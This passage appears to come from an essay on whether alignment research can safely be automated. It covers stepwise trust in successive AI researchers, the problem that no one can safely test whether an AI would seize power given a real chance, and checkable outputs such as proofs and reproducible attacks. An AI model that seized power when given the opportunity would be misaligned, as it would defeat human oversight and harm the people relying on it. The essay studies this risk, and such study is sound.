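People can at first do checks up to level 10, which is enough for the first AI researcher. Its help raises their limit to 15, which is enough for the successor, whose help raises it to 18. That isn't enough for the superintelligence, so they must stop and find another way to improve their checking. The chain was still useful, because they couldn't have got from 10 to 18 alone. If trusting the first AI researcher had needed a check at level 21, the plan would only have restated the original problem.

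The hardest thing to check may be whether an AI would seize power if it had a real opportunity, and nobody can safely test this by giving it one. If a weaker AI has no such opportunity, people can use its work without knowing what it would do with one. This is the main reason to think the first step is easier. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to help much. Anthropic's trial is some evidence against this, since its AI agents produced better fixes for known faults than experienced researchers did. But the trial doesn't show that such agents could solve the problems that arise only with a superintelligence.

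People can also make progress without trusting the AI, if it produces work they can check themselves. A formal proof is the best case. An attack that makes a supposedly safe system misbehave is nearly as good, because anyone can rerun it. An AI's assurance that the next generation is safe adds nothing unless people have independent evidence that such assurances tend to be right.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* observed that AI companies can measure progress in capabilities by something as simple as revenue and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and some of its failures would be permanent. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate. If so, the AIs that people need to check will improve faster than people's ability to check them, and each step will be harder than the last. Carlsmith thinks that slowing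 AI development would remain extremely important even if people succeeded in automating alignment research, because they would need time to use the automated research.
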